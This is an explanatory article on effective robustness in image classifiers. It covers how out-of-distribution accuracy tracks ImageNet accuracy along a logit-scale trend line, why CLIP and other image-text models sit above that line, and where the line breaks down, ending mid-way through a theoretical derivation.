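# Effective robustness and how pretraining data shapes out-of-distribution trend lines

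## Trend lines and how effective robustness is measured

Effective robustness compares a machine-learning model's accuracy on unfamiliar test data with the accuracy one would expect from its score on familiar data. Researchers use it mostly for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The familiar data, called the in-distribution (ID) test set, consists of held-out examples meant to match the data the model learned from. The unfamiliar data, called the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, has the same task and labels but comes from a different collection process or shows a different style. Taori, Dave and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), a study of 204 image classifiers. A year later, OpenAI's CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, scored far higher on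 it than earlier classifiers. Much of the later research aims to explain that result, and some researchers dispute how large the advantage is.

Effective robustness is needed because a model that scores higher on shifted data may simply be more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one model gets 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two sets, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues would like to call the first model more robust. Standard accuracy is a confounder because it raises shifted accuracy whether or not the model has any special resistance to the shift.

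The drop also changes with accuracy, so comparing drops directly doesn't solve the problem. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new ImageNet test set and ran existing models on it. AlexNet, an early deep network, fell 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%. PNASNet, the most accurate model on the original test set, fell 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%. A smaller drop may therefore reflect only higher accuracy. We need an estimate of the OOD accuracy that is normal for a given ID accuracy. Such an estimate is possible because, over large collections of models, the two accuracies fall close to a common line.

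### ImageNet and five shifted test sets

Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million labelled training images. The usual ID test set is ImageNet's validation set. Five other collections commonly serve as OOD test sets, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, use all of them:

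- ImageNetV2 has 10,000 new images, which Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, down to the photo site (Flickr), the upload period and the instructions to crowd workers.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, chose exactly the material that ImageNet's annotators had orders to leave out.
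- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes.
- ObjectNet has photographs of everyday objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints, a design that Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, adopted so that models could not lean on the usual setting of an object.
- ImageNet-A has unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had misclassified.

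All five are natural distribution shifts, meaning the images are real and unaltered. Synthetic shifts start from existing test images and add noise, blur or small alterations computed to fool a network (adversarial changes). Taori and colleagues treat the two separately because resistance to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of performance on natural ones.

A drop on these sets would mean little if the new images were mislabelled or impossible to recognise. Taori and colleagues therefore chose test sets whose labels people had reviewed, and they cite an experiment in which humans scored about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. So an ideal classifier should lose almost nothing between those two. (ObjectNet's labels have drawn some criticism, though a substantial drop remained after a correction for it.)

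The ID and OOD test sets also have to cover the same classes. Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories also occur in ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 of ObjectNet's 50,000 images in those categories. For such test sets, Taori and colleagues compute ID accuracy only on the matching ImageNet classes, which can change it a great deal. A ResNet-50 gets about 76% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but Hendrycks and colleagues report 92.1% on the 200 classes that ImageNet-R uses, and 36.1% on ImageNet-R itself. "ID accuracy" on an ImageNet-R plot is therefore a different quantity from "ID accuracy" on an ImageNetV2 plot, even though both come from ImageNet.

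### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a training method and the set of models OpenAI trained with it. An ordinary ImageNet classifier learns from class labels. It scores each of the 1,000 classes, and training raises the score of the correct one. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used captions instead. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, and they kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset.

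Two networks train together on these image-caption pairs. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. Both vectors are then mapped linearly into a shared space, where their cosine similarity measures how closely they point in the same direction. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 for CLIP) and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. Training raises the similarities of the N real pairs and lowers those of the N² − N mismatches. The loss combines two cross-entropies, one for choosing the right caption for each image and one for choosing the right image for each caption. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but gave that up because the model learned ImageNet's classes much more slowly that way.

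The trained encoders can classify images with no further training. The text encoder turns each class name, placed in a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the image, and the prediction is the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. This amounts to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder rather than from training on labelled examples.

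This is zero-shot classification. Radford and colleagues use the term for datasets the model has not trained on, whereas in computer vision it more often refers to categories absent from the training data. The 400 million captioned pictures used for training presumably include many dogs, so dogs would not be zero-shot in that second sense.

The wording of the template affects the result. A bare class name can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" is both a machine and a bird), and captions are rarely one word long. The template alone added 1.3 points on ImageNet, and averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model then reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. Because the two models have equal ID accuracy, any difference in their OOD accuracy must have another cause. Fang and colleagues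 report that most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while the CLIP models lose about 6.

### The baseline function

Most pairs of models don't match so conveniently, so one needs a prediction for every level of ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 "standard" models, which had trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet training set and used no technique aimed at robustness. The procedure is to measure each model's ID and OOD accuracy, transform both numbers, and fit a straight line by linear regression. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the result as

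β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here x is the ID accuracy as a fraction, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and expit is the inverse operation, expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The regression supplies the slope w and the intercept b. The effective robustness of a model f is then its actual OOD accuracy minus the predicted one:

ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc_id(f))

A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model above it has positive ρ. ρ is in percentage points of OOD accuracy because expit converts the prediction back to an accuracy before the subtraction.

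The logit transformation is used because accuracy is bounded between 0 and 1, while a straight line is unbounded. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to the untransformed ImageNet numbers and got new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points. This line describes their models well, but taken literally it predicts 90.8% on the new test set for a perfect classifier and a negative score for any model below about 18% on the original. The logit spreads the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, stretching it most near the ends. Going from 50% to 55% covers 0.20 on the logit scale, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, covers 0.75. Taori and colleagues justify using the logit by reporting that it gave the best linear fits of the scalings they tried.

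Some papers use the probit instead of the logit. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plots each accuracy x as Φ⁻¹(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The two transforms have much the same shape. Both are zero at 50% accuracy and go to negative infinity at 0% and positive infinity at 100%. The paper reports that either one gives considerably more precise linear trends than raw accuracy. Their numerical scales differ, though, so an intercept from a probit fit can't be used in the logit formula.

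A single line doesn't fit the results on ImageNet-A. The test set contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%, with 200 classes). Above a ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fit the models below and above this threshold separately, and Shi and colleagues leave the test set out.

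### A worked calculation

Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and b = −0.6, and a new model has an ID accuracy of 76%. The logit of 0.76 is 1.153. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.553, and expit(0.553) is 0.635, so the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 63.5%. If the model's actual OOD accuracy is 70%, its effective robustness is about 6.5 points.

These parameters are invented, but they aren't far from the real ImageNetV2 data. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, scores 78.3% on ImageNet. The illustrative line predicts 66.4% for it, and Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%. For AlexNet the prediction is 41.6% against a measured 44.0%, so a proper fit would have a somewhat different slope. The same line can also settle the hypothetical pair from the beginning:

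| Illustrative model | ID accuracy | Predicted OOD | Actual OOD | ρ (points) | Drop from ID to OOD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 76% | 63.5% | 70% | +6.5 | 6 |
| First of the pair | 80% | 68.7% | 75% | +6.3 | 5 |
| Second of the pair | 90% | 83.2% | 76% | −7.2 | 14 |

The second model of the pair has the highest OOD accuracy in the table, but that accuracy is well below what the trend line predicts for a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy.

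With 10,000 test images, sampling error gives a single accuracy a 95% confidence interval of up to about one point either way, so a ρ of half a point on ImageNetV2 is weak evidence of effective robustness, while 6.5 points is far outside the noise. The same gap above the line on the logit scale also gives a smaller ρ when accuracy is near 100%. The new model is about 0.29 above the line, but a model at 95% ID accuracy with the same gap would have a ρ of only 2.1 points, because its predicted accuracy leaves less room for improvement. Comparing ρ between models with very different accuracies is therefore risky, and papers usually show the whole scatter plot along with the number.

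### Relative robustness

A technique can raise ρ and still make a model worse. If it lowers ID accuracy sharply and OOD accuracy a little, the prediction falls faster than the score does, and the model ends up above the line with less accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore pair ρ with a second quantity, relative robustness. For a model f and the version f′ that results from applying some technique to it,

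τ(f′) = acc_ood(f′) − acc_ood(f)

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" says that a useful technique should make both effective robustness (ρ) and relative robustness (τ) positive. A change that only moves a model up the existing trend line gives a positive τ but leaves ρ near zero.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, can place a model above the trend line while lowering its OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained ResNet-50 variants on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which scores a classifier on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. On average, the variants were 4.3 points above the line (ρ) but 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 (τ = −8.5). Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar case on ImageNet-R. Adversarial training cut the gap between ID and OOD error rates from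 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because error rose more on ordinary photographs (from 7.9% to 25.1%) than on renditions (from 63.9% to 68.6%, a τ of −4.7).

Relative robustness compares a model with the model it was modified from. Zero-shot CLIP has no such predecessor because it wasn't made by modifying an existing ImageNet classifier. Radford and colleagues describe relative robustness more loosely, as any improvement in OOD accuracy. Comparisons between CLIP and ImageNet models rely almost entirely on effective robustness, ρ.

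### What the number leaves out

Effective robustness is the residual from a regression, so it measures neither the absolute accuracy gap nor overall accuracy. On the illustrative line, a model with 76% ID accuracy and ρ = 0 loses 12.5 points under the shift, and the model with ρ = 6.5 still loses 6. A model that scores 40% ID and 35% OOD has a ρ of 8.2 on the same line, higher than anything in the table, but it misclassifies most images in both test sets.

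Effective robustness (ρ) also depends on which baseline models and which ID test set define the line. Adding models that lie above the current line to the fit would raise the line and lower every model's ρ. Shi and colleagues dispute the use of ImageNet as the ID test set for models that never trained on it.

The value of ρ does not show which examples a model gets wrong. Two models with the same pair of accuracies have the same ρ, even if one fails on unusual viewpoints and the other on cluttered backgrounds.

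ρ does not identify the causes of effective robustness. CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in its images, its captions, its loss function and how it produces a label, and ρ combines the effects of all these differences. Some have little to do with what the network learned about pictures. For example, two video-based test sets use broader categories than ImageNet, so an ImageNet classifier has to pool its predictions over the matching narrower classes. For "person", these are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. CLIP can use the test set's own class names. When Radford and colleagues switched from pooling to each dataset's own names, CLIP's average effective robustness over seven natural shifts rose by 5 points, with no change to its weights. Most of the gain came from a few datasets.

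## Surveys of trained models: the common line and the models above it

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same test images. Recht and colleagues wanted to know how much of the reported progress was specific to those images, and the common line first appeared in their study.

Besides the new ImageNet test set, they built one for CIFAR-10, a popular set of small images in ten classes. It has 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind CIFAR-10, with the same mix of search keywords in each class as in the original. Two of the authors, both graduate students, did the labelling, which paid students had done for the original. The models covered a decade of research and included methods older than deep networks.

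Recht and colleagues split the change in error from the old test set S to the new test set S′ into three parts. With L for the error rate, and D and D′ for the distributions behind the two test sets, the split is

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D, measures how far tuning on S has pushed the error on S below the true error. The distribution gap, L_D − L_D′, measures how much harder or easier the new images are. The generalization gap, L_D′ − L_S′, is sampling error, which is too small here to explain drops of ten points. We can't separate adaptivity from a change in difficulty with a single model. Comparing many models can help, because later models reflect more tuning on S. If tuning caused the drops, the gains of later models should shrink or vanish on the new images.

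Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both ImageNet test sets, and the top model on the old one came third on the new one. The fitted slope was 1.11 for ImageNet (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19) and 1.69 for CIFAR-10 (1.63 to 1.76), so each point gained on the old test set came with, on average, more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their candidate pool.

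Whether later models are also more robust depends on how the drop in performance is measured. PNASNet lost fewer accuracy points than AlexNet, but its error rate grew by 63% (from 17.1% to 27.8%), compared with 29% for AlexNet (from 43.5% to 56.0%). The stable ranking doesn't depend on this choice, so it is better evidence against overfitting.

### 204 models in 213 test conditions

ImageNetV2 is a careful copy of the original test set, so a tight line there might be a special case. Taori and colleagues checked whether the line also holds on less similar data, and whether any known technique moves a model above it. They tested 78 standard models, which define the baseline, 86 models that used a technique aimed at robustness, and 30 trained on substantially more data. These counts add up to 194, but the paper gives the total as 204. Most of the 213 test conditions are synthetic, including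 38 kinds of corruption such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, and seven are natural shifts.

The line also held on other test sets, though less closely. The fit's r², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, 0.95 on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 on single frames from YTBB-Robust, a similar test set made from YouTube videos. Taori and colleagues attribute the looser fit on YTBB-Robust mainly to its categories, which match ImageNet's poorly. The video sets are also small, with 2,530 images in YTBB-Robust and 1,109 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

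Individual models can deviate from the line even when r² is 1.00, because that figure is rounded and the models range so widely in accuracy that a one-point deviation barely affects it. GoogLeNet, an old network trained without extra data or a robustness technique, is 1.0 point above the ImageNetV2 line, while a Wide ResNet-101 is 0.9 points below it. This spread is useful for judging how far the exceptions are from the line.

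Among models at least as accurate as a ResNet-50, the exceptions on ImageNetV2 had nearly all trained on more data:

| Model | Extra training data | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images in 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | about +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | JFT-300M, 300 million images held by Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | −0.23 |

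Only the ResNet-152 is clearly outside the range of ordinary models, but its lower ImageNet accuracy limits the benefit. It scores 2.1 points below a standard ResNet-152 on ImageNet and within about a point of it on ImageNetV2. The Instagram result is more convincing because several models have similar effective robustness, from 1.3 to 1.6 points. EfficientNet-L2 and the ResNet-101 both used JFT-300M but differ in effective robustness, so a large dataset doesn't guarantee it. Models pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes were slightly below the line, by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

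These exceptions are small only on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, some models trained on extra data reached a ρ of 29.1 points before CLIP existed. The best were again the Instagram models and Noisy Student, while several models trained on 100 million Flickr images or the full ImageNet collection had a ρ near or below zero. Taori and colleagues warn that the Instagram images may include many renditions, which ImageNet mostly lacks. They had asked the dataset's creators how many it contains but did not yet have an estimate. If renditions are common there, ImageNet-R is much less "out of distribution" for the Instagram models than for a standard ResNet.

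Techniques that don't change the training dataset did worse, though some helped on individual shifts. A model combining adversarial training with layers that remove noise from its internal features had a ρ of 22.7 on ImageNet-R. It also gained accuracy there (τ = 5.7), unlike the adversarially trained network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network, had a ρ of 11.2 on ImageNet-R when combined with AugMix, another augmentation method. It gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Training on JPEG-compressed images helped on YTBB-Robust (ρ = 5.4, τ = 6.3) but not on the other natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found that resistance to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and resistance to adversarial attacks had almost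 no correlation with it (−0.05). Only more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and its effects were uneven.

### Other datasets and other kinds of model

All of this evidence comes from ImageNet or something close to it, and mostly from deep networks. Miller and colleagues widened both. They evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests, kernel machines and logistic regression, on tasks that range from satellite photographs to estimating the pose of household objects. Their fits use the probit scale:

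| Familiar data | Shifted data | What changes | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | New images, same procedure | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | New images, same procedure | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | Synthetic corruption | 0.990 | 790 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, altered | Lighting and texture of rendered objects | 0.975 | 39 |
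| FMoW (satellite) | FMoW, later years | Date, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam (wildlife), pretrained models | iWildCam, new cameras | Camera position, light, background | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | iWildCam, new cameras | Camera position, light, background | 0.536 | 63 |

The CIFAR-10 results are the most surprising, because methods with almost nothing in common fall on the same line. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares a picture with stored examples, while a deep network learns its own features, yet the nearest-neighbour classifier loses about as much accuracy on new images as expected of a deep network with the same score. Changing a model's size, regularization or optimizer, stopping training early, or training on a random fraction of the data moved the model along the line. The result for smaller training sets matters for explanations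 based on dataset size.

The wildlife row deserves more caution than Miller and colleagues give it when they list it among their precise trends. For models trained from scratch, its R² is 0.536, so the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. Predictions from the line and any value of ρ computed from it would be rough.

Pretraining on another dataset had no consistent effect on the trend line. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on each task. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite data, these networks were more accurate on both test sets but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife data, they formed a different line. One conjecture in the paper is that ImageNet contains objects photographed from many viewpoints, which helps with a new camera in a forest but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.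 The benefit would then depend on how well the pretraining data matches the particular shift, but the paper does not test this directly.

Another experiment tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. The experiment enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and restricted the classifiers' answers to the ImageNet categories that correspond to CIFAR-10 classes. These classifiers formed a separate line above the usual CIFAR-10 line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. Two CLIP models, also not trained on CIFAR-10, were only slightly above the usual line and below the ImageNet classifiers' line.

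On CIFAR-10 and its replica, plain supervised classifiers trained without captions had more effective robustness than CLIP, which is a reason for caution in interpreting CLIP's results. A model that never trained on CIFAR-10 has no advantage on the CIFAR-10 test set, so its score there may be low relative to its score on other data, and a low ID score raises ρ. The separate line still fell short of equal accuracy, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that the newer images are also harder for current methods.

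### CLIP at matched ImageNet accuracy

Before CLIP, then, no model had been more than about two points above the ImageNetV2 line at useful accuracy, and larger gains elsewhere didn't hold across test sets. Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on the ImageNet validation set:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
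|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

Averaged over the five shifted sets, the ResNet-101 gets 32.5% and CLIP gets 73.7%. All the zero-shot CLIP models in the study, which had different sizes and two kinds of image encoder, were well above the line of ImageNet models. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also shows OpenAI's zero-shot models substantially above the baseline fit for the average over these five test sets.

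On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-101 is almost exactly on the line in Taori and colleagues' data (ρ = 0.01), so CLIP's 5.8-point advantage over it is close to CLIP's ρ and nearly three times the largest earlier value. The other four differences can't be read as ρ in this way. Three of these test sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, and two models with the same overall accuracy on the 1,000 classes may differ on the 113 or 200 that a test set includes.

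ImageNet-A exaggerates the contrast most, because it consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that model trained on the same data. ResNet-101's score of 2.7% is close to what this selection guarantees. The images weren't selected against CLIP, so part of the 74-point gap measures how much CLIP's mistakes differ from a ResNet's. CLIP can still recognise most of these images.

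Across the other four sets, the advantage is smallest where the new images most resemble ImageNet. CLIP's advantage is 6 points on ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, but 35 on sketches and 51 on renditions, both of which are rare in ImageNet. One would expect this pattern if CLIP's captioned web images include many drawings, toys and paintings. ObjectNet fits that explanation less neatly, because it contains ordinary photographs of household objects, yet the advantage is still 40 points. ObjectNet's odd angles and backgrounds may also be more common on the web than in ImageNet, but the comparison alone can't establish that.

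OpenAI reports in *CLIP*, its announcement of the model, that CLIP closes the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. This gap is the difference between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift, and 75% is the best case among the CLIP models. OpenAI conjectures that the gap arises because models trained on a benchmark "cheat", like a student who prepares for an exam using only past papers. A zero-shot model can't do this because it has never trained on the benchmark. Radford and colleagues make the argument in terms of spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in one dataset and fail elsewhere. If all the ImageNet photographs of some fish show it in an angler's hands, an ImageNet classifier can score well by recognising hands. A model that never trained on ImageNet should not learn this pattern unless its own training data contains it.

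The conjecture fits Miller and colleagues' experiment with ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10. But it doesn't easily explain the size of the effect, since CLIP also wasn't trained on CIFAR-10 and got only a slight advantage. Radford and colleagues write that the results don't necessarily mean supervised training on ImageNet causes the gap, and they name CLIP's large and varied dataset and its use of language as other possible causes.

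CLIP's advantage is also specific to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP models with corresponding standard models on a wider set of tests. CLIP had higher effective robustness on the natural shifts, and higher plain accuracy on all of them except ImageNetV2. On the benchmark's other tests, it generally did no better than the standard models.

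### Later image-text models

Other groups soon repeated the result with their own data. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's ALIGN, which was trained on 1.8 billion web images with their accompanying text, filtered much more lightly than OpenAI's data. Its zero-shot scores were about 76% on ImageNet, 70% on ImageNetV2, 76% on ImageNet-A and 92% on ImageNet-R, all within a few points of CLIP's. CLIP's position above the line therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's list of search queries. ALIGN doesn't narrow the causes further, because it also combines web data, captions and a contrastive loss.

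BASIC, a larger Google model from Pham, Dai and colleagues' *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021), scored higher than CLIP on both ImageNet and the same five shifted sets. It reached 85.7% on ImageNet without ImageNet's labelled training images, and averaged about 84% on the shifted sets. Zero-shot models can therefore stand above the line even at high ImageNet accuracy, which CLIP's more modest accuracy could not show.

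Progress since then has been mostly on the shifted sets. Meta's largest Perception Encoder, from Bolya, Huang and colleagues' *Perception Encoder* (2025), scores about 85% zero-shot on ImageNet, no better than BASIC. It scores about 80% on ImageNetV2, 88% on ObjectNet and 93% on ImageNet-A. Its scores on the supposedly harder ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are higher than its ImageNet score, partly because those sets have far fewer classes than ImageNet's 1,000. It still loses about five points on ImageNetV2. On the illustrative line from the first section, a model at 85% on ImageNet would score about 76% on ImageNetV2, so the Perception Encoder is roughly four points above the line.

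These scores also make the older test sets less useful for comparing models. As models pass 90% on ImageNet-A, bad labels and ambiguous pictures make up a growing share of the remaining errors, so small differences between models mean little.

### Where the line bends or disappears

The curve on ImageNet-A bends because its creators filtered the images against one model, which makes the test very hard for that model and similar models, but not necessarily for others. Taori and colleagues compare ImageNet-A with Swag, a similarly filtered test of common-sense reasoning about text. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

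Camelyon17 is a more serious exception, because nobody selected its images to make models fail. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour, and the shifted test data comes from a hospital that isn't in the training set. Hospitals stain and photograph their samples differently. Miller and colleagues found no precise trend. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to about 95%. Heavy data augmentation reduced the variation, but neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed it.

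Miller and colleagues suspect that repetition in the data contributes to this. Patches from the same slide look alike, so thousands of test images may amount to far fewer independent ones. They simulated this repetition on CIFAR-10 by building datasets from many altered copies of a few pictures. The spread in OOD accuracy grew much more when the test set was repetitive than when the training set was.

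Effective robustness has no clear meaning on Camelyon17 because models there don't follow a common line, so there is no expected accuracy to subtract. Two ordinary models with the same ID score can differ by 45 points in OOD accuracy.

Even a simple synthetic change can disrupt the linear trend. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 test images, the R² of the linear fit fell to 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels that real CIFAR-10 images have, R² rose to 0.93, consistent with the Gaussian model they propose for the trend. The size of a change therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the trend will hold.

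In these cases ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy weakly. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) report that on several real datasets, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. They argue that earlier surveys could miss this because of the models those surveys included. The argument is plausible for the ImageNet surveys, because almost every public model was built to maximise accuracy on a standard test set. A model that gave up some of that accuracy to avoid an unreliable cue would rarely have been published. Without such models, a survey can show a clear upward trend even where there is a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy.

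In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) criticize the test sets of benchmarks meant to reveal reliance on spurious correlations. Suppose a background predicts the label in the training data and the relation reverses in the shifted data. Using the background then raises a model's accuracy on the training distribution and lowers it on the shifted data, so models that rely on it more should appear further right and lower on the scatter plot. A tight rising line suggests that the relation didn't reverse, or reversed too weakly to matter. On this view, many popular benchmarks show a line because they don't test for the failure they were built to detect.

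This criticism limits what high effective robustness (ρ) can mean. ImageNetV2 has one of the tightest lines, and it was designed to match ImageNet in every respect, including any misleading backgrounds. A model above that line handles slightly harder images of the same kind unusually well, but it could still depend on backgrounds as much as any other model. The criticism applies less to ObjectNet, whose designers deliberately broke the usual link between objects and their settings. Results on ObjectNet also follow a line, with an r² of 0.95, so a good linear fit doesn't prove that a test set leaves spurious cues intact.

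### Why surveys cannot identify the cause

A survey takes models as their makers left them. That works well for finding the line, because hundreds of classifiers share a training set and differ in nearly everything else. It works badly for explaining CLIP, which differs from those classifiers in several respects at once. Fang, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, the slides for a talk on their paper, list the candidates:

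- the size of the training set, 400 million examples against 1.2 million;
- where the training images come from;
- language during training, in the form of captions;
- language at test time, in the form of text templates for the classes;
- the contrastive loss, where standard models use cross-entropy over class labels.

Architecture and model size could also explain CLIP's advantage, although CLIP models of several sizes and two architectures all lie above the line. None of the surveyed collections contains a model trained on CLIP's images with ordinary labels, or on ImageNet's images with CLIP-style captions. Without such models, a regression can't show which difference is responsible for the advantage, however many other models it includes.

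The earlier exceptions give some reason to look at the data first. Instagram-trained models were above the line without a contrastive loss or a text encoder, so a model can have some effective robustness without either. But their extra images were labeled with hashtags, which are also a kind of language, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the language. Fang and colleagues point out the same difficulty in comparing a caption-trained model with an ImageNet classifier. The two have usually seen different kinds of images, and that difference alone could produce the gap.

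Inspecting the datasets would help, but OpenAI kept CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs private. Researchers outside the company can't count how many of its training images resemble those in the test sets, such as sketches, toys or oddly placed chairs.

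## Mathematical explanations of why accuracies line up

The definition of accuracy doesn't guarantee that models will fall on a line. Two classifiers that both get 76% on ImageNet may be right about different images. If the shifted test set has fewer images of the kind that only one of them recognises, that model will lose more accuracy than the other. The results on Camelyon17 showed that this does happen.

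Classical theory allows such differences. Its guarantees have the form

|acc_ID − acc_OOD| ≤ d

where d is a distance between the two data distributions, for example the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. As Miller and colleagues point out, a bound like this only confines models to a band around equal accuracy. With d = 0.2, a model with 80% ID accuracy could score anywhere from 60% to 100% under the shift. OOD accuracy becomes predictable only when d is tiny, and then the two accuracies must be almost equal. The measured lines are narrow but well below equal accuracy, so they need a different explanation.

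### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive an approximately linear trend from two assumptions. The first is that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong, an event whose probability they call the dominance probability. The second is that, for any three models, each pattern of right and wrong answers is about as likely under the new distribution as under the old one.

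If the dominance probability is exactly zero for three models of increasing accuracy, every ID image belongs to one of four groups. The table gives their shares for models with 60%, 70% and 80% ID accuracy. The first OOD column is invented, and the second comes from a counterexample by Mania and Sra.

| Models that are right | ID share | OOD share, similar ratios | OOD share, unequal ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
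| All three | 60% | 46% | 50% |
| Only models 2 and 3 | 10% | 11% | 40% |
| Only model 3 | 10% | 11% | 0% |
| None | 20% | 32% | 10% |

Model 2 gets right everything that model 1 does, plus the second group. If that group's share is p₂₃ in the ID data and q₂₃ in the OOD data, going from model 1 to model 2 adds p₂₃ to ID accuracy and q₂₃ to OOD accuracy, so the segment between them has slope q₂₃/p₂₃. Likewise, the segment from model 2 to model 3 has slope q₃/p₃. The three points are on one line when the two slopes are equal.

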